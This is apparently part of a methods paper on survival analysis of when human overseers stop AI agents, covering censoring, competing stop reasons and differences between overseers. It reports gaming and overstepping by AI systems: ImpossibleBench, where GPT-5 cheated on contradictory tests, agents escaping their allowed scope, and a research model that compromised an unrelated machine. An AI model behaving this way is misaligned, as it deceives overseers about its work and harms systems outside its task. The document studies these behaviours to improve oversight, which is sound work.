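Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Informative Censoring*, checked such weights against known outcomes. They studied 441 COVID-19 patients who had received plasma from recovered patients in five New York hospitals. Healthier patients went home sooner, so those still in hospital were increasingly likely to die. Death records showed that 24.0% of all the patients had died within 30 days. The standard method, which treated going home as censoring unrelated to the risk of death, gave 43.1%. The weighted method gave 22.8%, with a confidence interval from 14.6% to 30.2%. Assuming that everyone who went home survived gave a slightly better estimate, 24.6%, because nearly all of them did survive. The equivalent assumption for agents is that nobody would have stopped the runs that disappeared, which would be a poor assumption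 if a filter had ended those runs because it classed them as dangerous.

### Budgets chosen by the experimenter

The weights are most reliable when the experimenter decides who drops out. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. An automatic classifier checks each response, which avoids the problem of inattention, but the sampling budget limits how many responses can be checked. If one response in a million is unsafe, ten samples will almost certainly contain none, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the prompt is safe.

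Davidov and colleagues predict a lower bound L for each prompt so that the first unsafe response comes at or after L for 90% of prompts. They calibrate a model's predictions, which may be wrong, on held-out prompts. They can check whether a prompt's bound was too high only if its budget is at least L, so they weight each usable prompt by 1 / P(budget ≥ L).

Suppose L is 50 for each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt gets 50 samples with probability 0.2 and none otherwise. About 200 prompts get samples. If 20 of them produce an unsafe response too early, the estimated share of wrong bounds is 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 10%, which just meets the target. Davidov and colleagues raise the bounds as far as they can while keeping this share within the target. They also choose the sampling probabilities to keep the average weight small, since large weights make the estimate noisy.

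The experimenters may give different prompts different budgets, but they must set them before seeing any responses. If they cut sampling short whenever the first few responses looked harmless, the budget would depend on the outcome and the guarantee would fail. It would also fail if an operator gave more steps to agents that seemed to be behaving well.

The test used 99,442 prompts designed to measure toxicity and about 30 million responses from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. Budgets drawn without regard to the prompt produced invalid bounds when the total budget was small, because few of them were large enough to test the predictions. The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, but not within a chosen group, such as the prompts with the lowest bounds. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the old ones. "Unsafe" here means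 whatever the toxicity classifier flagged.

### Bounds when the reason is unknown

Logs often record that a run ended but not why. The analyst then can't tell from the data whether the missing runs were riskier than the rest, but can still work out how wrong the estimate could be. Lillelund and colleagues describe this problem for competing events, where the first event hides when the others would have happened.

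Suppose that 30 of the 60 runs end before level 7 for unknown reasons, and the overseer stops 12 of the other 30. The hazard at level 7 is 12/60 = 0.2 if she would have stopped none of the missing runs, and 42/60 = 0.7 if she would have stopped them all. The 0.2 that came from the wrong denominator is therefore the lowest value compatible with the data. If the analyst assumes that her hazard for the missing runs is between half and twice the 0.4 observed in the other 30, the range narrows to 0.3 to 0.6.

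Medical statisticians narrow their bounds in similar ways. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) uses doctors' estimates of the longest time a patient could be expected to survive after dropping out. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) instead assumes a formula, called a copula, that links the time of the event with the time of dropping out. The analyst sets the strength of this link with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 0 when the two times are unrelated and 1 when the runs that drop out first are always those that the overseer would have stopped first. The analyst then repeats the calculation for a range of tau values and reports how much the result changes.

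Even wide bounds can be enough to find the boundary. A range of 0.2 to 0.7 leaves her strictness at level 7 uncertain, but it excludes 0, so she objects to that level, barring accidental stops. Runs that end before she can react matter more at levels where she makes no stops. If 20 of 100 runs at level 5 end this way and she stops none of the rest, the hazard there could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the boundary could be at 5.

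### Agents retrained on earlier stops

Developers collect stops partly to train the agent to avoid them, which makes later stops rarer. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system for supervising several robots, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius.

Suppose all 1,000 runs of the original agent reach level 6 and the overseer stops 400 there. After retraining, only 50 of 1,000 runs get that far, and she stops 20. Stops at level 6 have fallen from 40% to 2% of all runs, which makes it look as if she has changed her mind. The hazard, the share of runs reaching level 6 that she stops there, is still 0.4, but its standard error has risen from 0.015 to 0.07. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in medicine. A model warns of dangerously low blood pressure, doctors treat the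 patient in time, and the model then appears to have overestimated the risk.

An analyst who fits the model only to the newest runs will gradually lose the evidence about the dangerous levels. Pooling all rounds keeps that evidence, but only if the features describe the situation well enough that level 6 means the same thing in every round. The features may not do this, because a retrained agent gets into trouble in different ways. *RaC* (2025) found that in conventional intervention data, the share of frames that show a person recovering from a mistake dropped sharply in later rounds.

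Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, isolated this effect by rerunning a simulated robot's whole training without one of its three users. With that user present, the other two intervened for somewhat different reasons and in different places, but not more often, so counting interventions would have missed the change. The users were scripts that never grew bored or trusting, so the effect on real overseers could be larger. As a control, Pathak and Krishna had each user correct the original robot instead of the retrained one, which made each user's corrections independent of the others'. Developers could similarly set aside some runs for the original agent, if it is safe enough to run.

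Retraining can also make a mistaken boundary permanent. If an analyst wrongly puts the boundary at 4 and the developers train the agent to stay below it, no later run will show that the overseer accepts levels 4 and 5, and the retraining will appear to have worked because the stops are absent.

Choosing where runs start can help an analyst keep collecting such evidence. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that one robot policy succeeded 86% of the time, and that 95% of its failures came from 25% of the starting positions. If starting positions were drawn evenly, the operator would have less and less to do as the robot improved. They therefore start some runs where the robot failed in the previous round and the rest in the least explored positions. For the same number of supervised runs, this improved the robot more than even sampling did. An analyst of stops could use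 the same approach to keep enough runs at levels 4 to 7, and could correct for the selection because he knows how he chose the starting positions. But an overseer who knows that a run starts where an earlier one failed will probably watch it more closely, so the analyst would still need to record her attention.

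## Stops made for reasons other than danger

Even a complete record of stops contains many that have nothing to do with danger. An analyst who treats every stop as a safety objection will conclude that the overseer objects to levels of risk the overseer actually accepts. The analyst can avoid this error by modelling each reason for stopping separately, if the reasons are known.

### Why people interrupt agents

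The largest body of evidence concerns the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic took a sample of 500,000 interruptions and had Claude read each one with the surrounding session, then group the apparent reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
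| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

None of these groups is specifically about danger. Stops for danger may be among the corrections or the 32% of interruptions outside the five groups. The last four groups add up to 36%, so at least a third of the interruptions probably had nothing to do with danger, unless "doing too much" includes agents that overstepped their task. The reasons are also Claude's guesses, since nobody asked the users.

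Surveys cover why overseers usually step in, not why they made particular stops. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, who described stepping in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. The third reason is the closest to a limit on what the agent may do, because an agent that edits files outside its task has gone beyond what the overseer accepted, even if the edits are harmless.

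An agent often ends its turn before the user has any reason to interrupt. Anthropic examined 500,000 turns that Claude had ended itself, and found that it had stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of them and to get approval before acting in 11%. If an agent always asks for approval before actions its overseer would object to, she will never need to stop it for danger, so the record of her stops won't show what she considers unsafe.

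Users also often object only after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they waited for it to finish and then sent a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Most of these complaints presumably concerned code quality, but they were about ten times as common as interruptions, so an analyst should read the user's next message before counting the steps of an uninterrupted turn as accepted.

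Anthropic found that the interruption rate rises with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Experienced users could be watching more actively, but their turns may also be longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt set off about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If the newer users resemble the novices and the experienced ones the experts, the interruption rate per action falls slightly with experience, from 5% / 5 = 1% to 9% / 12 = 0.75%. This comparison is rough, because the earlier study sorted people by sessions completed and the later one by the skill they showed at the task.

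### One hazard for each reason

The cause-specific hazard is the hazard of an ending for one reason, k:

h_k(t) = P(T = t, reason = k | T ≥ t)

The analyst estimates the hazard for reason k in the same way as the overall hazard h(t), but counts only the stops made for reason k. The risk set still contains every run that has not yet ended for any reason. The hazards for the separate reasons add up to h(t).

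Suppose the overseer in the running example also loses patience with probability 0.1 at each level. Of 1,000 runs, she halts 469 out of impatience before level 6, and the other 531 reach it. She halts 213 of those at level 6 for danger and 53 out of impatience. Danger halts at level 6 have dropped from 40% to 21% of all runs, but the cause-specific hazard is still 213/531 = 0.4.

If the analyst pooled stops for danger with stops for impatience, the hazard would be 0.1 up to level 5 and 0.5 from level 6 on. He could still see the jump because the overseer's impatience is constant. If her impatience grew with every step, the pooled hazard would climb gradually, much as it does for an overseer who looks ahead, and the boundary would be hard to see. Deleting the runs she stopped out of impatience is as wrong as deleting runs with expired budgets, and would raise the estimated hazard of stopping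 for danger at level 6 from 0.4 to 0.5.

Piller and colleagues describe fitting these hazards with either a separate model for each reason or a single model with several outcomes. The single model has an advantage when stops are common. In continuous time, the likelihood splits into one part for each reason, so fitting separate models loses nothing. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) points out that the likelihood does not split this way in discrete time. For example, a run that passes level 6 contributes 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the likelihood, whereas two separate binary models would imply 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Separate models can still estimate each hazard well, but the fitted hazards can add up to more than 1.

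The cumulative incidence is the probability that a run has ended for reason k by step t. For a run that begins at step 1, it is

F_k(t) = h_k(1) × S(0) + h_k(2) × S(1) + … + h_k(t) × S(t − 1)

where S(0) = 1 and S is the survival function for endings of any kind. The Aalen–Johansen estimator puts the observed hazards into this formula and uses the Kaplan–Meier curve for S. Suppose that 1,000 runs begin, and at step 1 the overseer stops 100 for danger while another 100 finish. Budgets then expire for 400 of the remaining 800, and at step 2 she stops 40 of the last 400 for danger. The estimate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18. Dividing her 140 stops by 1,000 runs would give only 0.14, because she had no chance to stop the 400 expired runs at step 2.

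Analysts often make the opposite error by applying the Kaplan–Meier method to one reason and treating all other endings as censoring. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) gives an example from patients hospitalized with heart failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of death from cardiovascular disease within five years was 43.0%, but the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. The higher figure would apply only if patients could not die of anything else.

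### The right hazard for a boundary

The cumulative incidence depends on everything that can end a run, so it is a poor guide to what the overseer considers unsafe. Suppose that two agents work at an unsafe level, and that she stops either of them for danger with probability 0.1 at each step. The slow agent finishes its task with probability 0.1 at each step and the quick one with probability 0.4. For the slow agent, the eventual share of runs that end in a danger stop is

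0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8² + … = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5

and for the quick agent it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. An analyst who compared these shares would conclude that she objects more to the slow agent's work. In fact she responds to both in the same way, and the quick agent leaves her less time to act.

A popular regression model, the Fine–Gray model, has the same drawback because its purpose is to describe the cumulative incidence. It uses the subdistribution hazard, the probability of a stop for reason k among all runs that have not yet had a stop for that reason. Runs that have finished stay in this risk set, although nobody can stop them any more. With 1,000 runs of each agent, the two hazards are:

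| Step | Agent | Runs still going | Danger stops | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Quick | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Slow | 800 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.089 |
| 2 | Quick | 500 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 3 | Slow | 640 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.078 |
| 3 | Quick | 250 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.029 |

At step 3, for example, the slow agent's subdistribution hazard is 64 / (1,000 − 180). The hazard falls from step to step because finished runs accumulate in the denominator, as they do when a programmer pads finished runs with rows labelled 0. The Fine–Gray model keeps them there deliberately. Predicting how many runs overseers will halt requires the cumulative incidence, which can be calculated directly from this hazard.

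The difference also matters in real data. Among the heart failure patients, Austin and colleagues found that cancer multiplied the subdistribution hazard of cardiac death by 0.82, which looks protective. It multiplied the cause-specific hazard by 0.96, which is practically no effect. The subdistribution hazard was lower because cancer killed some patients before they could die of heart disease. In the same way, any feature that makes an agent finish sooner will look protective in a Fine–Gray model of danger stops.

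For these reasons the analyst should look for the boundary in the cause-specific hazard. *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives the same advice for any question about the mechanism behind an event. Fitting both models to see whether they agree is not a good check. *Competing risks and the clinical community* notes that a feature can multiply one of the two hazards by a constant but not both.

### Agents that end their own runs

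An agent can also end a run by giving up, or by doing something that no later stop can undo. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models these endings together. Time runs in attempts, and at each attempt a run can end in three ways, each with its own hazard:

- authorised completion (s);
- safe stopping (g), in which the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human;
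- scope escape (e), in which an action has an effect outside what the operator allowed.

The agent itself therefore makes most of the stops in this model. An overseer or automatic monitor adds a fourth hazard, d, only if it can terminate a run.

With a budget of K attempts, the probability of an escape is the cumulative incidence

F_E(K) = Σ e(t) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1))

where the sum runs from t = 1 to K and h = s + g + e + d. If the hazards are constant, this becomes

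F_E(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Bouke considers an agent that is equally likely to escape or complete its task at each attempt, when nothing else ends a run. With no limit on attempts, half of all runs end in escape. With a budget of 10 attempts, the probability of escape is 0.092 if each outcome has a 0.01 chance per attempt, and 0.446 if each has a 0.10 chance. A single escape rate reported at a fixed budget therefore reflects both the agent's inclination to escape and how quickly its runs end. If an overseer also terminates runs with probability d = 0.1 per attempt in the 0.01 case, the probability of escape with no limit on attempts falls from 0.5 to 0.01 / 0.12 = 0.083, although the agent is as inclined to escape as before.

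The same ambiguity affects a result from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task's specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on only 9% once it could flag a task for a human. It may have become less inclined to cheat at each attempt, or it may have stopped by flagging the task before it reached an attempt where it would have cheated. Bouke points out that the overall rates are consistent with more frequent stopping but don't rule out a change in the inclination to cheat.

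Bouke sets three requirements for estimating the hazards from logs. The budget must be fixed before the run. The definition of an attempt must also be fixed in advance and be the same in all conditions. The analyst must know how often the environment lets a forbidden attempt succeed. The escape hazard is the probability that the agent makes a forbidden attempt multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds, much as the observed hazard of a stop is the product of an overseer's attention and her response. Logging blocked attempts separately lets the analyst estimate both factors. If the agent knows its budget, the estimates are still valid for that budget but may not hold for another.

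Few evaluations come close to meeting these conditions. Bouke audited 102 and found that 79 either did not distinguish running out of budget from failing or did not mention the difference. Only 26 recorded safe stopping as a separate outcome, and only 20 of those did the same for overstepping. None released everything needed to estimate all the hazards. A second reader who checked a sample agreed only moderately with the first. Counting every unclear case as having recorded safe stopping raises the 26 to 38, still a minority.

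In one incident from the same audit, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Its record contains no stop, so Bouke recommends logging attempts to stop as well as successful stops. In Yue's case, such a log would include the messages she typed before she reached the computer. In another incident, an Anthropic research model broke off an attack after it realised that the computer it had already compromised was unrelated to its exercise. Bouke's model cannot represent that stop because it ends each run at the first escape. Overseers who react late will often stop an agent after the first harmful effect, so analysing their stops requires extending the model past that point.

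### Missing and mistaken reasons

Most logs show that someone stopped the agent but not why. The analyst can ask the overseer immediately after each stop, as Zhu and colleagues did to learn how late each intervention was, or provide one button for danger and another for everything else. Overseers may still mislabel some stops, either because danger sounds like a more respectable reason than boredom or because they acted on a vague suspicion and don't know which button to press.

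Danger stops may also be the most likely to lack a recorded reason, since someone who has to run to another computer to kill a program is unlikely to fill in a form. Suppose 1,000 runs reach level 6 and the overseer stops 400 for danger and 100 out of impatience, but gives no reason for 200 of the danger stops. Counting only the labelled stops gives a danger hazard of 200/1,000 = 0.2. If the analyst instead divides the unlabelled stops in the same 2:1 ratio as the labelled ones, the estimate is 0.33, which would be correct if reasons were missing equally often for both kinds of stop. The true value is 0.4, which the analyst would get only by assigning all the unlabelled stops to danger. Without further information, the analyst can say only that the hazard is between 0.2 and 0.4.

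The overseer's next action often reveals why she stopped the agent. If she reverts its changes, she probably objected to them, and if she runs the tests herself, she probably had all the help she needed. Baumann and colleagues used language models to sort users' messages into corrections, rejections and reports of failure, after checking the models against human labels. An analyst could sort the messages that follow an interruption in the same way. He may use later events to label a stop, but must not use them as features to predict it.

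Occasional errors in these labels do little damage if they are equally common at every level. Suppose that the method recognises 80% of danger stops and wrongly labels 10% of impatient stops as danger. In the example with impatience, the danger hazard appears to be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 up to level 5, and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.33 from level 6 on. The jump is smaller but in the right place. If the analyst knows the two error rates from a sample that people labelled by hand, he can restore its height:

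true hazard = (apparent hazard − 0.1 × total hazard) / (0.8 − 0.1) = (0.33 − 0.05) / 0.7 = 0.4

Labeling errors are worse when they depend on what the agent was doing. A language model that classifies deleting files as dangerous may label every stop during a deletion as a danger stop, including those made because the overseer was tired of waiting. The analyst would then infer the language model's safety boundary instead of the overseer's.

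If nothing in the log indicates why the overseers stopped the agent, a mixture model can estimate how likely each stop is to belong to each of several groups. Wu and colleagues used one to remove careless responses from their survey. The completion times of the 379 responses seemed to fall into a fast group and a slow group. They fitted a curve to each group and found that a response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either, so they excluded every response that took less than 13 minutes.

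For stops, one group could have a hazard that depends on the risk level and the other a hazard that depends on how long the overseer has been waiting. The probability that a given stop was for danger is then

h_danger / (h_danger + h_impatience)

or 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% from level 6 on in the example. The analyst starts with rough guesses for the two hazards, computes this probability for every stop, re-estimates the hazards with the probabilities as weights, and repeats the process until the numbers settle. This works only if risk and waiting time vary separately, as they do when the agent runs at different speeds. Even then, he obtains two patterns of stopping, and has to decide for himself which of them represents danger.

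### Stops that another reason prevented

An analyst who knows the reason for every stop may still want to know how often the overseer would have stopped the agent for danger if she had never lost patience. For each run, let Y₁ be the time when she would stop the agent for danger and Y₂ the time when she would stop it out of impatience. The log contains only the earlier time and the reason for that stop.

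*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that such data cannot show whether the two times are independent. For any set of observed times and reasons, some pair of independent times would have produced the same data. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened without one of the reasons.

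Tsiatis illustrates this with a formula in which the two times are related. With one of his choices of numbers, and time in minutes, it reads

P(Y₁ > t₁, Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1 t₁ − 0.2 t₂ − 0.02 t₁ t₂)

Because of the last term, the runs that would take longest to exhaust her patience tend to be those that would turn dangerous soonest, as might happen with fast agents. If she stopped runs only for danger, the probability of no stop within ten minutes would be exp(−0.1 × 10), or 37%. When she also stops runs out of impatience, the rate of danger stops among the runs still going after t minutes is 0.1 + 0.02t per minute, because her impatience tends to remove the runs that would have stayed safe longer. An analyst who assumes that the two kinds of stop are independent integrates this rate over ten minutes to get 1 + 1 = 2, and predicts that only exp(−2), or 14%, of runs would go that long without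 a danger stop.

The cause-specific hazard, 0.1 + 0.02t, is correct. It describes the runs that were still going, and estimating it requires no assumption about how the two times are related. *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* calls it and the cumulative incidence the basic quantities that such data can identify. The hazard is often enough to find a boundary. If the overseer stops some runs for danger at level 6, she objects to something at that level, whatever she would have done with the runs she had already stopped for being slow. How strongly she would object to the slow runs is uncertain unless the model's features capture what makes them different.

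Without the independence assumption, the analyst can only put limits on the answer. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit the statistician Peterson with the tightest limits at any single point in time. The overseer stops half of the slow agent's runs for danger and the other half finish first, so if no run had finished, she would eventually have stopped between 50% and 100% of them. For the quick agent, the range is 20% to 100%.

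Lillelund and colleagues report that recent models for competing risks usually assume instead that the events are independent among cases with the same features. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which features make the relation between the times identifiable, in models where a feature multiplies the hazard or stretches the time scale. But the analyst then relies on the form of the model, which is hard to verify when many runs end early.

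A better solution is to remove the other reasons for stopping when collecting the data. The developers can speed up the agent, give the overseer no other work to return to, and ask her to stop it only for danger, as Feldman and colleagues do. The analyst then observes stops for danger in runs that the overseer would otherwise have ended earlier out of impatience. However, an overseer told to look for danger may find more of it than she would in her ordinary work.

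## Differences between overseers

Overseers with the same instructions and the same boundary can still differ in how readily they stop an agent. If an analyst pools their stops, the hazard of stopping can fall from one level to the next even though no individual overseer's hazard does.

### Strict and lax overseers

Suppose that everyone's boundary in the running example is at 6. Half of the runs have a strict overseer, who stops the agent with probability 0.4 at each unsafe step, and the other half have a lax one, who does so with probability 0.1. In 2,000 runs, the numbers to expect are these:

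| Level | Runs still going, strict | Runs still going, lax | Stops | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 600 | 900 | 330 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 360 | 810 | 225 | 0.19 |

The strict overseers halt most of their runs early, so the lax ones supervise 50% of the remaining runs at level 6 and 69% at level 8. An analyst who used the hazard to measure how strongly people object would conclude that people object less to level 8 than to level 6. A per-step classifier with a threshold of 0.2 would label levels 6 and 7 unsafe and level 8 safe. The boundary is still visible in the pooled data, because the hazard jumps from 0 at level 5 to 0.25 at level 6.

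Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same effect among released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may be reforming. But the curve would look the same if some had a constant high risk and others a constant low one, since those at high risk would soon be back in prison. If π(t) is the share of remaining runs that have a strict overseer, the pooled hazard is

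π(t) × 0.4 + (1 − π(t)) × 0.1

and it approaches 0.1 as π(t) shrinks. When individual hazards are constant, the drop from one step to the next equals the variance of the hazards among the remaining runs, divided by one minus the pooled hazard. At level 6 this is 0.0225 / 0.75 = 0.03. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) derives the continuous-time version for mortgage borrowers, in which the variance alone gives the rate of decline.

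Pooling overseers can also hide a real increase in hazard. If every overseer's hazard rose by 10% with each level, the pooled hazard would still fall, from 0.25 to 0.24 to 0.23.

### Declining hazards in AI agents

The same problem affects a finding about how AI agents fail. The research organisation METR tests agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a human. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need. Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones) and about 0.37 for humans. The consistency of this result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as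 a Task Goes On* (2026), that the hazard declines during a task.

But METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Even if a model had a constant hazard on each task, the long tasks it completed would mostly be those on which its hazard was low, so its hazard would seem to fall. All the models faced roughly the same mix of tasks, so their similar results don't rule this out. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay and pointed out that the human data also combine people of different ability.

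*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards, the fitted parameter was 0.53. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same task, which share its difficulty, and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the hazard seemed to rise. That conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, but this was false in Zhao's own experiments. In one of them, a model got the first 24 steps of a calculation right in 697 of 800 runs when it had 24 steps to do, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48.

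Zhao needs this assumption because METR's data record whether a run succeeded but not where it failed. A log of stops records the step at which the overseer halted the agent, so an analysis of stops doesn't need the assumption. It does require repeated runs with the same overseer.

### Frailty and the number of stops it requires

An analyst needs at least two runs per overseer to tell whether overseers differ or everyone's hazard falls. In the example, 47% of runs get past level 8 without a stop. If every overseer had the same hazards of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.19, both runs would get past level 8 for 22% of overseers. With a mix of strict and lax overseers, the figure is 29%, because an overseer who lets one run through is more likely to let the other through too. With 200 overseers, this difference is only a little over two standard errors.

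A frailty model uses this kind of evidence. Frailty is an unobserved trait that raises or lowers a person's hazard throughout. With the complementary log-log link, the model is

log(−log(1 − h)) = α_t + β × x + log Z_i

where Z_i multiplies overseer i's rate of stopping at every step and averages 1 across overseers. In the example, Z is 1.66 for the strict overseers and 0.34 for the lax ones, a variance of 0.43. The analyst assumes a distribution for Z, often a gamma or lognormal, and estimates its variance. The model also learns about individuals. An overseer who has let one unsafe step pass has a 40% chance of being strict, down from 50%, and after three such steps the chance is 23%.

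The alternative is to give each overseer her own constant. This requires no assumption about how the trait is distributed, but anyone who has made no stops gets an estimated hazard of 0. That would happen to 35% of lax overseers who had each watched ten unsafe steps. A frailty model instead pulls such estimates towards the group's average, but it usually assumes that frailty is unrelated to the features. Separate constants avoid this assumption, which is false if a company gives its riskiest tasks to its strictest overseers.

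How many stops per person this takes depends on what else might explain the data. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, simulated event times in groups whose members share a frailty. For stops, each group would be an overseer and its members would be her runs. The total was always 300 runs, 30% of them censored. In some simulations the groups really differed, with a frailty variance of 0.25. In others they did not, but the effect of a feature faded over time, which can look like frailty. The table shows how often a test with gamma frailty reported differences between groups:

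| Runs per overseer | Overseers | Groups really differed | No difference, but a fading effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 66% | 9% |
| 5 | 60 | 83% | 6% |
| 10 | 30 | 93% | 5% |

For a fixed number of runs, it is better to have fewer overseers who each supervise more runs. Balan and Putter conclude that false alarms become acceptably rare at about ten observations per group, which here means about seven stops per person. A strict overseer makes seven stops in about 18 unsafe steps, and a lax one in about 70. Repeated events in one continuing history, such as halts after which the agent resumes, are harder to interpret, with a false-alarm rate of 31% at two events per person and still 10% at ten.

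With little data, evidence that people differ can depend on one person. One medical data set records at most two infections for each of 38 dialysis patients. In a model that included age and sex, the patients appeared to differ in frailty (p = 0.012), but the evidence disappeared when analysts left out one man. Even in simulations with 300 and 500 people, *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* found that the models underestimated the frailty variance, most of all when people differed a lot.

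### Experience

An analyst can measure some differences between overseers directly and add them to the model as features. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, examined expertise. In the study, 27 people watched the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once in each recording by giving the robot a new waypoint, which ended the run.

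The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Expertise explained 10% of the variation in timing that the other factors did not account for (partial eta squared = 0.10). The choice of recording, which determined what the robot was doing, had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.31).

The evidence for the effect of expertise is weaker than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. Only five participants were experienced, and the analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent although each person made four. If some people habitually intervene early, having a few of them among the novices could produce much of the difference. A frailty term for each participant would have accounted for this.

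The participants were helping a robot that was stuck or exploring inefficiently, so the study is better evidence of their patience than of what they considered dangerous. Confidence may be a poor basis for weighting overseers. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and intermediate operators 4.2, yet the novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone.

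### Three annotators and one run

Overseers may also disagree about which steps call for intervention. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people annotate a 56-action run in which a coding agent fixed a bug in an astronomy library. For each action, they marked whether someone should make the agent pause, reflect or clarify what it was doing. They used the same written rules and did not see each other's answers.

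The three overseers flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Krippendorff's alpha for the location of their flags was 0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two people, was 0.349, 0.092 and −0.181 for the three pairs. No action was flagged by all three, but this means little by itself because random flagging would produce only about 0.2 three-way matches on average.

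These measures count only exact matches, so two people who flagged neighbouring actions for the same reason would count as disagreeing. Modgil reports that people and automatic detectors tended to flag the same stretch of the run, roughly actions 29 to 50. The annotators may also have understood the task differently. One initially marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again with clearer instructions.

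These results all come from one run. An erratum later corrected the paper's explanation of why its automatic triggers fired so often. They fired often because the software that tracked the agent's supposed frustration could not register recovery. The agreement results did not use that software, so the error does not affect them.

### One boundary or several

Disagreement like this could be noise around a shared boundary, or overseers could have different boundaries. If they share one, the analyst estimates a single level b and uses frailty, attention and delay to explain why people stop the agent at different times. Adding overseers then improves the estimate of b. If boundaries differ, the analyst gives each overseer her own level b_i and estimates how these levels are distributed. Data from more overseers then makes the estimate of the spread more precise but does not reduce the spread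 itself. A frailty term can't represent different boundaries, because it multiplies a person's hazard at every level without moving her boundary.

Pooled stops may not show whether overseers have different boundaries or share one boundary but stop the agent less often when the danger is slight. Suppose half the overseers have their boundary at level 6 and half at level 7, and all of them stop unsafe steps with probability 0.4. The pooled hazard is then 0.2 at level 6 and 0.4 from level 7 on. It would be the same if every overseer's boundary were at level 6 and each stopped the agent with probability 0.2 at level 6 and 0.4 at higher levels.

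Repeated runs by the same people separate these cases. The table shows the share of overseers who would never have stopped the agent at level 6:

| Runs per overseer that reach level 6 | Everyone's boundary at 6 | Half at 6, half at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

After ten runs, overseers with different boundaries have split into two groups, one that sometimes stops the agent at level 6 and one that never does. Members of the second group could be lax or inattentive unless they readily stop the agent at level 7.

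A quicker test is to show overseers the same recording twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers. The disagreement is mostly noise if an overseer differs from her own earlier answers as much as from her colleagues', but not if she repeats her choices and still differs from her colleagues. The analyst can also show her the steps that only others flagged and ask whether she would accept them, since she may have missed them the first time. Her answer depends much less on attention or speed than her decision to halt the agent does.

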